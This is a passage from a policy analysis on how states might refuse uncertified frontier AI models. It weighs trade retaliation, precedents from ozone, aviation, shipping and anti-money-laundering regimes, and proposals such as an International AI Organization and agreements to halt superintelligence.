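None of these disputes concerned a model that might help someone build a weapon. The US government might be more tolerant of a refusal on those grounds, particularly if its own testers had found the same danger. But frontier AI matters more to it than advertising taxes, which could make it less tolerant.

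### Defences against retaliation

If Country A belongs to the EU, it can ask for help under the *anti-coercion instrument*, a law in force since December 2023. The law applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change a decision. A tariff meant to force the EU to readmit Model S would fit this description. The European Commission investigates, the member states decide by qualified majority whether there has been coercion, and the Commission then tries to negotiate. If negotiation fails, the EU can respond with tariffs, restrictions on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts.

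Using the EU's anti-coercion instrument can take many months, and the EU did not use it in its first two years. Governments may also disagree about defending a decision that benefits some of them more than others. The proposed digital tax has already divided them. France, Spain, Italy and Denmark support national taxes, while Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant to have an EU tax, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. Unlike a tax, the instrument does not need unanimity, but a government that fears retaliation could still argue against using it.

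Acting with other states would make retaliation more expensive for the United States, whose importers and consumers pay part of the cost of tariffs. But the size of the group alone may not deter the United States. In July 2026 it put tariffs on 60 economies at once over goods made with forced labour, and Hunton notes that the November proposals cover economies with about 65% of foreign GDP. A group would need to agree beforehand on a common response, or on compensation for a member that lost more exports than the others.

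Applying the same rule to every developer would help Country A at the WTO but may not satisfy the US government, since a neutral rule for frontier models will mostly affect American and Chinese companies. In *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026) accuse Korea of bias because the average competition fine for American companies was 21 times the average for Korean ones. Excluding fines for abusing a dominant position, the American average was still three times as high. These averages don't prove discrimination, because larger companies tend to receive larger fines. But Country A should expect critics to cite similar statistics about its refusals, and it should publish the reasons for each decision and the evidence from developers that passed.

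A narrow refusal, such as one limited to agents in critical services, would cost the developer much less revenue and give it less reason to ask Washington for help. Country A could also accept test results from the American government's own institute, CAISI. USTR would then find it difficult to describe the evidence as an unreasonable burden, because American developers would already have it.

Finally, Country A should settle the matter in its trade agreements before it needs to refuse any AI system. It could ask for a sentence stating that safety requirements for frontier AI are not barriers to digital trade, or for a side letter that lets regulators inspect model weights. The United States might demand something in return, but it will probably ask for less while no American model is at stake.

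## Learning from trade refusals in other treaties

Country A could more easily defend a refusal if many states enforced the same rule. Governments already restrict chemical trade, flights, shipping and banking involving those who don't meet a common standard. Four such regimes offer evidence about what makes a refusal work and how much of that would apply to AI models.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

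In 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut and later phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its trade rules, set out in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from states outside the treaty starting in 1990, and exports to those states starting in 1993. Members also had to list products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those products from non-members. Each member enforces the bans at its own borders.

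A country outside the treaty can end its exclusion by joining. It can also trade without joining if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data showing this. A member that hasn't accepted the controls on a newly added chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. States that jointly refused AI models could copy this rule, so that no member could keep open trade while ignoring later requirements.

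The bans were meant to bring states into the treaty and to stop producers from moving to states outside it. Brack, in a chapter on the Protocol's trade rules, notes that negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more. Another rule gave exporters a reason to recruit their own customers. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the treaty limits each member's consumption, which it defines as

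production + imports − exports

From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members from their official consumption. If a country made 100 tonnes, imported none and sold 20 tonnes to a non-member, its official consumption rose from 80 tonnes to 100. It could subtract the 20 tonnes again if it persuaded the importing country to join.

By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. In 2009, it became the first environmental treaty ratified by every state, according to de Anzizu (2023) in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. She gives the trade bans much of the credit, though she wrote for an environmental law group that was proposing similar bans for a treaty on plastics. The joining dates in LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* fit her view. South Korea joined in February 1992, and Paraguay,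 Samoa, the Seychelles and Romania joined within two months of each other around 1 January 1993, when the export ban began. But the treaty also offered developing countries money and ten extra years to phase out the chemicals, so we can't tell from the dates whether the bans, the money or the extra time persuaded them.

Substitutes probably mattered as much as the bans. In October 1986, DuPont, the major American producer of CFCs, announced that with the right incentives it could have alternatives on the market in volume within five years. American goods and services involving CFCs were worth $28 billion a year in 1987, and industries insisted that no acceptable alternative existed. The OECD cites case studies in which many American industries then gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than predicted.

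Country A should therefore be sceptical when developers say an assurance would be ruinously expensive. But a substitute may be harder to find for Model S than for a CFC. A chemist can look for a different molecule that cools a refrigerator without harming the ozone layer. A model that finds software flaws for a hospital's security team can also find them for an attacker, because both need the same ability. The problem is smaller for weapons, since few customers need a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious.

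### Goods made with CFCs

The Protocol also addresses goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent during manufacture. Members had until 1994 to decide whether banning imports of these goods from non-members was feasible. In 1993, they concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage, and asked their technical experts to review the question regularly. Members have not introduced a ban since.

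The decision gives no reasons, but it's easy to see a practical one. A customs officer can test the gas in a refrigerator but can't tell by looking whether a circuit board was cleaned with a CFC.

Trager and colleagues' proposal to ban goods whose supply chains contain uncertified AI would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Inspecting a chair would not reveal which model planned its delivery, and far more factories will use AI than ever used CFC solvents. A country could require importers to declare which models their suppliers use, but it could rarely prove a declaration false.

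### Airlines from poorly supervised states

Each state supervises its own airlines, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards for this supervision. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has checked whether other states meet them. Its inspectors examine a state's aviation laws, the training of its officials and how it licenses and inspects airlines. The FAA then puts the whole state in Category 1 if it meets the standards, or Category 2 if it doesn't.

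When a state has a Category 2 rating, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection, but they can't add new ones. American airlines also can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. The restrictions end when a new assessment finds that the state meets the standards.

States have hired staff and changed laws in response to actual or threatened downgrades. In January 2014, when a downgrade was imminent, India's cabinet approved the hiring of 75 more inspectors. The FAA downgraded the country anyway and restored its rating in April 2015. Mexico lost its rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. Thailand, downgraded in December 2015, took more than nine years to regain its rating. Its national airline had given up its last US route shortly before the downgrade, so Thailand may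 have had less reason to hurry. These cases don't show whether fewer planes crashed as a result.

The FAA's ratings are the closest existing model for jurisdictional certification, in which Country A would approve a state's whole system of AI oversight. The ratings work because the FAA applies standards that nearly all states had already accepted and because few airlines want to be shut out of the American market, but Country A has neither advantage. The United States would probably fail a strict rating of AI oversight today, because much of its national oversight relies on voluntary agreements.

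Country A could still copy the practice of freezing a service instead of ending it. Existing customers would keep Model S, but the developer couldn't sign up new ones until it provided the assurance. If its yearly profit in Country A would otherwise have grown from 200 million dollars to 300 million, the freeze would cost it 100 million without disrupting any hospitals. But existing customers could still misuse Model S, so a freeze suits a government that mainly wants to bargain and is a poor choice for one that fears an imminent attack.

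A state that relies on foreign certificates also has to know who issued them. De Anzizu describes how CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, lets members accept "comparable documentation" from states that haven't joined. Wildlife traders used those states to make illegal goods look legal. Members then decided to accept such documents only if the non-member state had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them. Without a similar register of assessors, Country A could admit Model S on a certificate from an office that had never tested a model.

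### Ships in foreign ports

A ship's owner can register it in almost any country, including some that barely inspect their fleets, so ports do their own checks. In 1982, European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, under which port inspectors board foreign ships and check whether they meet international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. Other regions later made similar agreements.

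Inspectors who find a serious danger, such as faulty lifeboats, detain the ship until the owner has dealt with it. Under the Paris rules, ships with repeated detentions can lose access to every port in the region, for at least three months the first time. They can return only after the owner shows that they meet the standards. Inspectors apply these standards even to ships registered in states that never joined the conventions, so an owner can't avoid them by registering a ship there.

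In the Paris region, the share of inspections that ended in detention fell from about 9.5% in 2000 to about 3% in 2019, and has since risen to around 4%. Better maintenance probably explains some of the fall. But inspectors also changed how they select ships, and owners may have moved some of their worst vessels to other regions.

Port inspection doesn't require cooperation from the state where the ship is registered, which makes it attractive to a country that can't influence American or Chinese regulators. But it depends on the ship coming into port, and Model S can stay on servers abroad. The best equivalent of a port is a data centre in Country A, where every idle day would cost a foreign developer money.

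The Paris members also share their inspection records, so inspectors in Hamburg can see that a ship was detained in Rotterdam. States that refuse AI models could likewise share test results and the hashes of refused files. This would require few resources and would make it harder for a developer to try one government after another until a weak assessor approved its model.

### Countries with weak controls on money laundering

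The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons. Assessors from other countries and international bodies check whether a country has the right laws and whether they work. A country that does badly normally gets a year to improve. If it still has serious weaknesses, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The FATF puts the worst cases, which have included Iran and North Korea, on a separate "black list" and can call on all countries to take countermeasures against them.

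Banks often respond to a country's grey-listing with slower payments, extra questions or closed accounts, even though the FATF can't fine anyone and doesn't tell banks to stop dealing with listed countries. They react because their own regulators punish them for handling dirty money. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. To get off the list, a country has to complete an agreed plan, and assessors visit to confirm that the changes are real.

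By the FATF's own count, the share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The FATF found much less improvement in practice. For example, fewer than a tenth of the countries assessed were effective at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies. The lists were only one influence on these countries, which also had technical help and pressure from their neighbours.

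If Country A asked developers only for written policies, it could expect a similar gap between the policies and what the developers do. The tests and audits in Model S's assurance file would guard against this.

Country A could also publish a list of models without an assurance before banning any. Insurers might then charge hospitals more for using Model S, and cloud firms might drop Model W. But banks can be fined, which is why they take the FATF's lists seriously, so Country A would first have to make companies liable for damage caused by a listed model. The FATF's lists also benefit because most international dollar payments pass through a few large banks, and Country A controls no comparable bottleneck.

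### Which conditions AI models share

The table compares the four regimes with Models S and W.

| | Something to stop | Agreed test | Substitutes | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Containers and refrigerators | Chemical analysis | Other chemicals, often cheaper than feared | Few large producers |
| Flights | Aircraft | ICAO standards | Other airlines | One aviation authority per state |
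| Ships | A ship in port | International conventions | Other ships | Thousands of owners |
| Banking | Payments that banks record | The 40 recommendations | Other countries' banks | Few banks for large dollar payments |
| Model S | Accounts and payments, or a local data centre | None yet | Other models, often without an assurance | About five frontier developers |
| Model W | Hosted copies, but not private ones | None yet | Other open models, or paid services | Few developers, but anyone can copy |

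Some of these conditions matter less than they seem to. Inspectors can control thousands of shipowners because every shipowner needs ports. The FATF gets results even though no physical object is involved, because banks keep records. Model S is similar to banking in that its developer keeps accounts and charges its customers.

However, all four regimes have an agreed test. Agreeing on one was easiest for CFCs, because a sample either contains the chemical or doesn't, and a tonne of it does the same damage wherever someone releases it. An AI model's danger depends on its safeguards, the software around it and who is using it. The standards for aircraft and ships are a better comparison, since they also cover complicated machines and the people who run them. Governments spent decades writing those standards, often after disasters. They could write a first version for AI much faster but would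 have to revise it far more often.

Even with an agreed test, Model W would be harder to keep out than CFCs. The OECD lists illegal trade among the Protocol's remaining problems, but a CFC smuggler who sells one tonne has to find another to keep selling, while someone who smuggles one copy of Model W into Country A can copy it for everyone there.

### Which treaties achieve their aims

Individual success stories can mislead because people tend to remember the treaties that worked. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine, which produced 199 estimates for 53 treaties. They converted the estimates to a common statistical scale and compared six policy areas.

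Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. In these five areas, enforcement mechanisms, such as fines or expulsion, were the only design feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency had no such association.

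The study doesn't show that trade rules make treaties work. The category it found successful is treaties about trade and finance, most of which open markets, whereas refusing AI models closes one. The Montreal Protocol uses trade bans, but it is an environmental treaty. An agreement to refuse dangerous models would probably count as a security treaty with an enforcement mechanism, so the study's finding about enforcement is the relevant one. That finding fits imperfectly, because fines and expulsion punish members that break the rules, while the Protocol's bans mainly pressure states that haven't joined.

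The sample is also small and unusual. Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, so the study covers about one in 5,000, and only those whose effects someone had tried to measure. The effects of some treaties are hard to measure. Every state has ratified the Montreal Protocol, for example, so there are no non-members to compare its members with today.

A more serious problem is that states choose which treaties to join. A government that already intends to lower its tariffs has little to lose by signing a treaty that requires it, and the treaty then appears to have caused the change. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how badly this can mislead researchers. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies of outcomes with little or no connection to trade, such as torture or whether a country has a legislature. They then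 added membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor to each analysis as a placebo, a factor that should have little or no effect.

Membership appeared to have a statistically significant effect 34% of the time, more than three times as often as expected by chance. Results for CITES were similar, and it even appeared to reduce infant mortality by 8.1%. The usual statistical corrections didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

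This is a good reason to doubt that trade treaties work as well as Hoffman and colleagues' results suggest. It doesn't explain why treaties in other areas did so badly, because their members also chose to join, and that should have made those treaties look better than they were. The enforcement result has the same weakness as the trade result, because governments may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply.

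Treaties appeared to have their largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller ones at ratification and none when they came into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman thinks this is because governments influence one another while they negotiate, but the first to sign may have already decided to change. If Hoffman is right, developers and their home governments might start to adjust while states are still discussing a joint refusal.

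Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to work better. Poirier suggests in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that groups of fewer than about five may be more like-minded or feel more accountable to one another. But a larger group has more leverage over a developer. Drawing on the Montreal Protocol, a few states with big markets could get both advantages by agreeing on strict rules first, then opening the agreement to any state that accepts them. The trade ban would give other states a reason to join.

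## Proposals for states to refuse together

Trager and colleagues modelled their 2023 proposal on the international rules for aviation, shipping and banking. Two later plans aim to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, on the grounds that it poses the most extreme loss-of-control risk. One starts with middle powers and the other with the United States and China.

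### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would write minimum safety standards with national regulators and certify the states that meet them. To be certified, a state would need to put the standards into law and have a regulator able to enforce them. The IAIO could also judge results, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering, so a state that passed the laws but didn't enforce them would not qualify.

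In the version they describe in most detail, national regulators would issue three kinds of licence. The thresholds are examples.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anyone who trains or deploys a model that takes more than 10^24 operations to train | Describe the data, training method and hardware beforehand, and have the risks evaluated |
| Firm | Developers that use more than a set amount of computing power | Show that systems are secure and past projects followed the rules |
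| Data centre | Operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips | Refuse unlicensed developers, account for every chip and report frontier training |

The regulator in Model S's home state would license the model, its developer and the data centre. Country A would only check whether that state had an IAIO certificate. A reckless developer could therefore get its model into Country A if its home regulator missed a problem.

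Frontier states might fear that foreign inspectors would steal their developers' methods. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspections to domestic regulators, which would act as a "firewall". This only partly solves the problem, because the IAIO needs to know about technical progress to keep its standards up to date. If a secret discovery let developers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold should fall, but the state that knew why might not want to tell anyone. That state could recommend a lower threshold without giving a reason, but other states would then be less likely to agree.

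The IAIO's board could reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues want governments to agree on the structure within six months of a summit. They point out that 52 governments negotiated the treaty that created the aviation agency ICAO in about a month in 1944. But they acknowledge that powerful states had more similar interests in aviation than they have in AI.

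The proposal covers only civilian AI. A military laboratory could lose control of a model without its government breaking any IAIO rule.

### Making enforcement a condition of certification

IAIO members would admit AI products only from certified states, and could refuse to sell chips and other inputs to uncertified ones. In the weaker version of the plan, the IAIO asks members to put these restrictions into law. In the stronger version, a state that doesn't do so loses its own certificate after a transition period.

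The stronger version addresses the free-rider problem. Suppose that refusing uncertified AI would cost Country A 300 million dollars a year, while most of the resulting safety would benefit other countries. Country A would prefer to let other countries do the refusing, and they would prefer the same. If enforcement is a condition of certification, however, members will shut out the AI products of any country that admits uncertified AI. If Country A's firms earn 800 million dollars a year in the other members' markets, Country A will enforce the ban. It is weighing access to a market against the cost of compliance, as a developer does.

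Governments normally need political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement. This rule would make punishment the default, and members would need the political will to change the international rules together if they wanted to spare a powerful ally. Trager and colleagues say that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

An IAIO board would still have to revoke a state's certificate. It could decertify a small state fairly easily, but decertifying the state with the largest market would hurt every other member's exporters, so the board might ignore that state's violations. Ignoring them would be harder if certificates expired automatically unless independent assessors renewed them.

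### How one exit could undo the agreement

Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left the agreement, others could follow, reducing it to its weaker version or destroying it.

Suppose the agreement has one large member and four small ones, A, B, C and D. Each small state's certificate protects $800 million a year in profit, with $500 million from the large market and $100 million from each of the other three small markets. Enforcing the ban costs A $150 million a year, B $250 million, C $350 million and D $450 million, so all four gain from membership.

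| Situation | Yearly value of a certificate to each small member | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|
| All five are members | 800 million | Nobody |
| The large state has left | 300 million | C and D |
| C and D have left too | 100 million | A and B |

The small states can still sell to the large market after it leaves, but it now admits products from everyone, so a certificate no longer makes any difference there. If D had left instead, a certificate would still have been worth 700 million to the others, and none of them would have followed.

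The cascade would be worse if the large state also made the best models. The state would lose its certificate, so the remaining members would have to refuse those models, and enforcement would become more burdensome just as certificates lost most of their value.

### An electric bicycle at customs

Trager and colleagues describe the scope of the import rule in several ways. One passage applies it to "relevant AI products". The summary extends it to goods whose supply chains integrate AI from uncertified states. The broadest version, in a list of states' duties, would apply to "any AI involved in product development".

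Suppose that an electric bicycle arrives at Country A's main port, and its app plans routes using Model S, which comes from an uncertified state. A programmer also used Model S to write some of the motor's control code, an engineer used it to design the frame, and the factory used it to order parts.

The customs declaration gives the product's type, value and country of origin. It doesn't mention AI, so Country A would first need to require a new declaration from the importer, which customs officers could then try to check.

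| Use of Model S | What officers could find |
|---|---|
| Planning routes in the app | A connection to the developer's servers, unless the bicycle maker's own server passes the requests on |
| Writing code for the motor | Perhaps some typical habits of style, but no proof |
| Designing the frame | Nothing in the metal |
| Ordering parts | Nothing in the bicycle, and perhaps a bill at the factory |

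Documents wouldn't help much with the last three uses. If the bicycle maker has 40 suppliers and each uses five AI tools, the importer has to collect 200 statements. Even if each one is 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is

0.99^200 ≈ 13%

Most importers would therefore sign a false declaration without knowing it. Officers could prosecute them only if an employee or a leaked invoice exposed the mistake.

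Trager and colleagues point to timber certification, which tracks wood from the forest to the shop, and to new standards for recording the history of digital files. For the bicycle's app, the regulator that licensed a model could sign a statement of where the developer trained it, and the app's maker could pass the statement on. But the statement would not show that nobody used another model along the way. An auditor can catch a sawmill that sells more certified planks than its certified logs could yield, but has no similar way to calculate how many AI models an engineer consulted.

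### The American presumption about Xinjiang

The United States restricts some goods because of how they were made, even though customs officers can't see this by inspecting them. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, customs has presumed since June 2022 that goods made wholly or partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, or by certain listed companies, involve forced labour. It can stop these goods without proving that they do. The importer has to either show that the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or the listed companies, or provide "clear and convincing evidence" that they were not made with forced labour.

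By mid-2025, customs officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments under this law. Officers can't tell from a shirt whether forced labour was used to make it, but they can ask for records of every step from the cotton field to the sewing machine. Laboratories can also compare chemical traces in the cotton with samples from different regions. The tests aren't perfect, but officers can use them to challenge suspicious paperwork.

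Country A could similarly presume that a product contains uncertified AI until the importer proves otherwise, but deciding which products to suspect would be difficult. Most of the world's factories do no business in Xinjiang, whereas Model S is available almost everywhere, so the bicycle could come from a certified state and still depend on it. A presumption that covered every product whose makers might have used Model S would cover nearly all imports. Importers would also have to prove that thousands of employees had never used a chatbot.

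A narrower presumption might work. Country A could list the refused models and presume that an app or robot runs on one of them if its maker won't name the model. Officers could test some of these products, and the maker would have contracts and bills identifying its real supplier. The rule wouldn't cover the code, the frame or the parts orders, but Model S can't cause much harm inside Country A through a finished bicycle frame.

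### A middle-power agreement against superintelligence

Under a later plan, middle powers would sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. It does not assume that the United States or China will cooperate at first. The plan argues that middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence, and that if they side with a superpower, they can only hope it will avoid disaster and respect their independence after it wins.

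The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then, no member would have to bear the economic cost of sanctions too weak to work. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30% of world output but only about 9% of its people. They would have to recruit India, or several countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. The population requirement would give large developing countries considerable bargaining power over the terms.

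From the start, members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and control exports of AI hardware and software to them. If an outsider pursued dangerous research without submitting to inspections, members would respond with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would define in advance which research triggered which penalty. All members would act at once, which should make it harder for the outsider to retaliate against just one.

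In extreme cases, the agreement would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so members could claim a right to pre-emptive self-defence. The drafters hope this won't be necessary, because each superpower could badly weaken its rival by joining the group first.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, begin instead with the superpowers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which considers superintelligence built with current methods a threat to human survival. They estimate that an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

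Their agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, whereas Trager and colleagues would only require a licence at that level. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Members would move any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, into monitored data centres. People could keep using existing models, but the halt might last for decades.

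Members would also restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. At this rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

and developers could then train it without asking anyone.

Pressure on outsiders begins with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. In Scher and colleagues' draft, members would normally try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. If these failed, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. They would have to limit the damage, explain their target publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and they could not annex territory. Other members would promise not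 to treat such a strike as aggression, but a non-member would not be bound by that promise and might go to war.

Import refusal plays only a minor part in this plan. In an essay about countries outside the agreement, MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services developed there. It reasons that foreign developers who neglected safety could otherwise undercut members' own firms. Denying chips to those countries does much more to stop them from building a dangerous model, and a group that included the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all advanced chips.

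| | IAIO | Middle-power agreement | US- and China-led agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Common minimum standards for civilian AI | Prevent superintelligence | Halt progress toward superintelligence |
| Imports from outsiders | No AI products, and in the widest version no goods made with their AI | Restrictions on AI services | Bans on AI services, according to MIRI's essay |
| Exports to outsiders | Optional controls on chips, models and other inputs | Controls on AI hardware and software | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment |
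| Strongest measure | Exclusion from trade in AI | Economic isolation, then force in extreme cases | Sabotage, seizure or military strikes |
| How outsiders end the pressure | Obtain certification | Join the inspection system | Join and accept monitoring |

The IAIO plan comes closest to refusing AI systems because they lack assurances, since a developer can keep building and selling better models if its government supervises it properly. Under the other two plans, no assurance available today would be enough to permit superintelligence.

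### The New Delhi summit

Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start setting up the IAIO. Governments have since held summits at Bletchley Park in the UK and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but have not created such an organisation. Fortune (2026) reports that many people hoped the New Delhi meeting in February 2026 would give middle powers a way to shape AI.

Before the summit, the Asia Society, a policy and cultural organisation, listed "conditional access to models" among India's priorities. The phrase appears in a discussion of spreading AI more fairly between rich and poor countries, where the concern is getting access to models. Out of context, it sounds like a call to admit models only if they are safe.

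The final declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) begins with the idea that all of humanity should share in AI's benefits. It doesn't mention frontier AI, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. IAPS also found that companies' voluntary commitments focused much less on severe risks than their Seoul commitments had. The United States used the summit to encourage other countries to adopt American AI under local control.

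No government appears to have publicly taken up joint refusal on safety grounds since then. Some may have discussed it privately, but the summit gave them little reason to, because most participants wanted more access to frontier models.

### Whether a small group could succeed

A small group may have too little leverage to change what frontier developers do. Trager and colleagues would let a few states begin and admit others later. They think certification would become extremely desirable once most large markets required it, but they don't explain how the group would hold together until then. The group could start with a requirement that is easy to meet, such as prompt reports of break-ins.

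The middle-power agreement avoids the early costs by waiting for enough members, though governments may never reach the 20% thresholds. MIRI argues that partial membership is enough if the members control the chips. That is plausible for an agreement led by the United States and China, but most middle powers other than the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan don't make critical chips or the equipment to make them.

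Technical progress could also weaken any restriction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and suggests that guiding AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. MIRI would address this by restricting research and letting a technical body adjust the thresholds quickly. That might delay the problem for years, but governments would have to monitor researchers as well as chips. The IAIO could lower its thresholds too, but it would then have to license many more developers.

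### American opposition

A group of middle powers would also have to withstand the United States. Trager and colleagues try to make the IAIO attractive to Washington by offering it influence over the standards and leaving secrets with American regulators. The offer is reasonable if Washington wants common rules, but much less tempting if it mainly wants to sell American AI.

A critic of the middle-power agreement objects that the United States could pressure members one at a time, making early defection attractive. One of the drafters acknowledged that the first version didn't address this and suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. Such penalties could discourage states from joining, and they would punish a country that had already suffered American tariffs. Compensating members for lost exports might hold the group together better.

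The same drafter thinks members must sincerely believe superintelligence could cause human extinction or permanent domination by a superpower. A government that believed this would be hard to bribe with lower tariffs and might accept losses far above those in the earlier retaliation example. But the plan would depend on a belief that few governments have shown.

The proposal acknowledges that even complete economic isolation might not stop American or Chinese leaders if they expected to build superintelligence soon and gain a decisive advantage from it. Force would then be the only option left, and middle powers could hardly threaten a nuclear-armed state without putting themselves in enormous danger.

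Another difficulty for the plan led by the superpowers is holding China to its obligations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements but uses its power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. Scher and colleagues would have each superpower check the other with its own intelligence services rather than trust it. Members would also have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours once the agreement's Executive Council approved an inspection. But the council would decide on inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites, although refusing would itself look suspicious.

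### Rival blocs

Joint refusals could divide the world into groups that reject each other's models. If the United States and its allies recognised only their own certificates and China set up a competing scheme, developers would have to choose which standard to meet, and a country outside both groups could buy whichever model was cheaper. Trager and colleagues accept that a club of like-minded states could weaken a standard's legitimacy elsewhere. They suggest combining a modest global standard with stricter rules inside the club.

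Stauffacher would base obligations on what a system can do, regardless of who built it, so that rivals could accept them. This would remove one reason for competing schemes, but China and the United States would still have to trust each other's tests.

Brookings suggests that middle powers work within Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, where their interests align with Washington's, and build independent capacity where they need to. Forethought goes further and recommends that liberal democracies help the United States beat China and use America's need for their help as leverage in bargaining over their own future. A joint ban on American models would damage that relationship. Allies in an American-led group could still improve safety by making access to their chipmaking equipment or data centres conditional on outside testing, but they would have less freedom to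 refuse an American model that failed.

### Poorer states

A certification scheme could exclude poorer countries because they can't afford a regulator, even if none of their companies builds dangerous AI. Trager and colleagues would let such countries ask the IAIO to monitor their firms but keep the power to impose penalties themselves. They cite Kyrgyzstan, which got help from experts from four countries after an ICAO audit in 2016, and training courses from three more countries.

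Monitoring wouldn't solve the problem of goods made with uncertified AI. A clothing factory in a poor country might use a free copy of Model W to plan its work because it can't afford a paid service. If rich countries banned its shirts, the factory would suffer for a choice that put nobody at risk. A rule limited to apps and robots would avoid this.

Poorer states also have reasons to stay out of a scheme even if it meets its safety aims. Stauffacher notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He expects them to reject any binding regime that seems designed to protect the lead of countries that already have the technology. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for restrictions, but many developing countries think the nuclear powers provided too little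 access.

His remedy is to fund access early, for example through shared regional data centres and open models adapted to local languages. MIRI similarly proposes giving members access to monitored computing power for beneficial uses, and wants richer members to share the costs. These offers would make joining more attractive, but open models create a conflict with refusal. If rich countries refuse Model W and poorer ones depend on it, the group needs to pay for a safer substitute before the ban begins, or its poorest members would give up the most useful AI they can afford.
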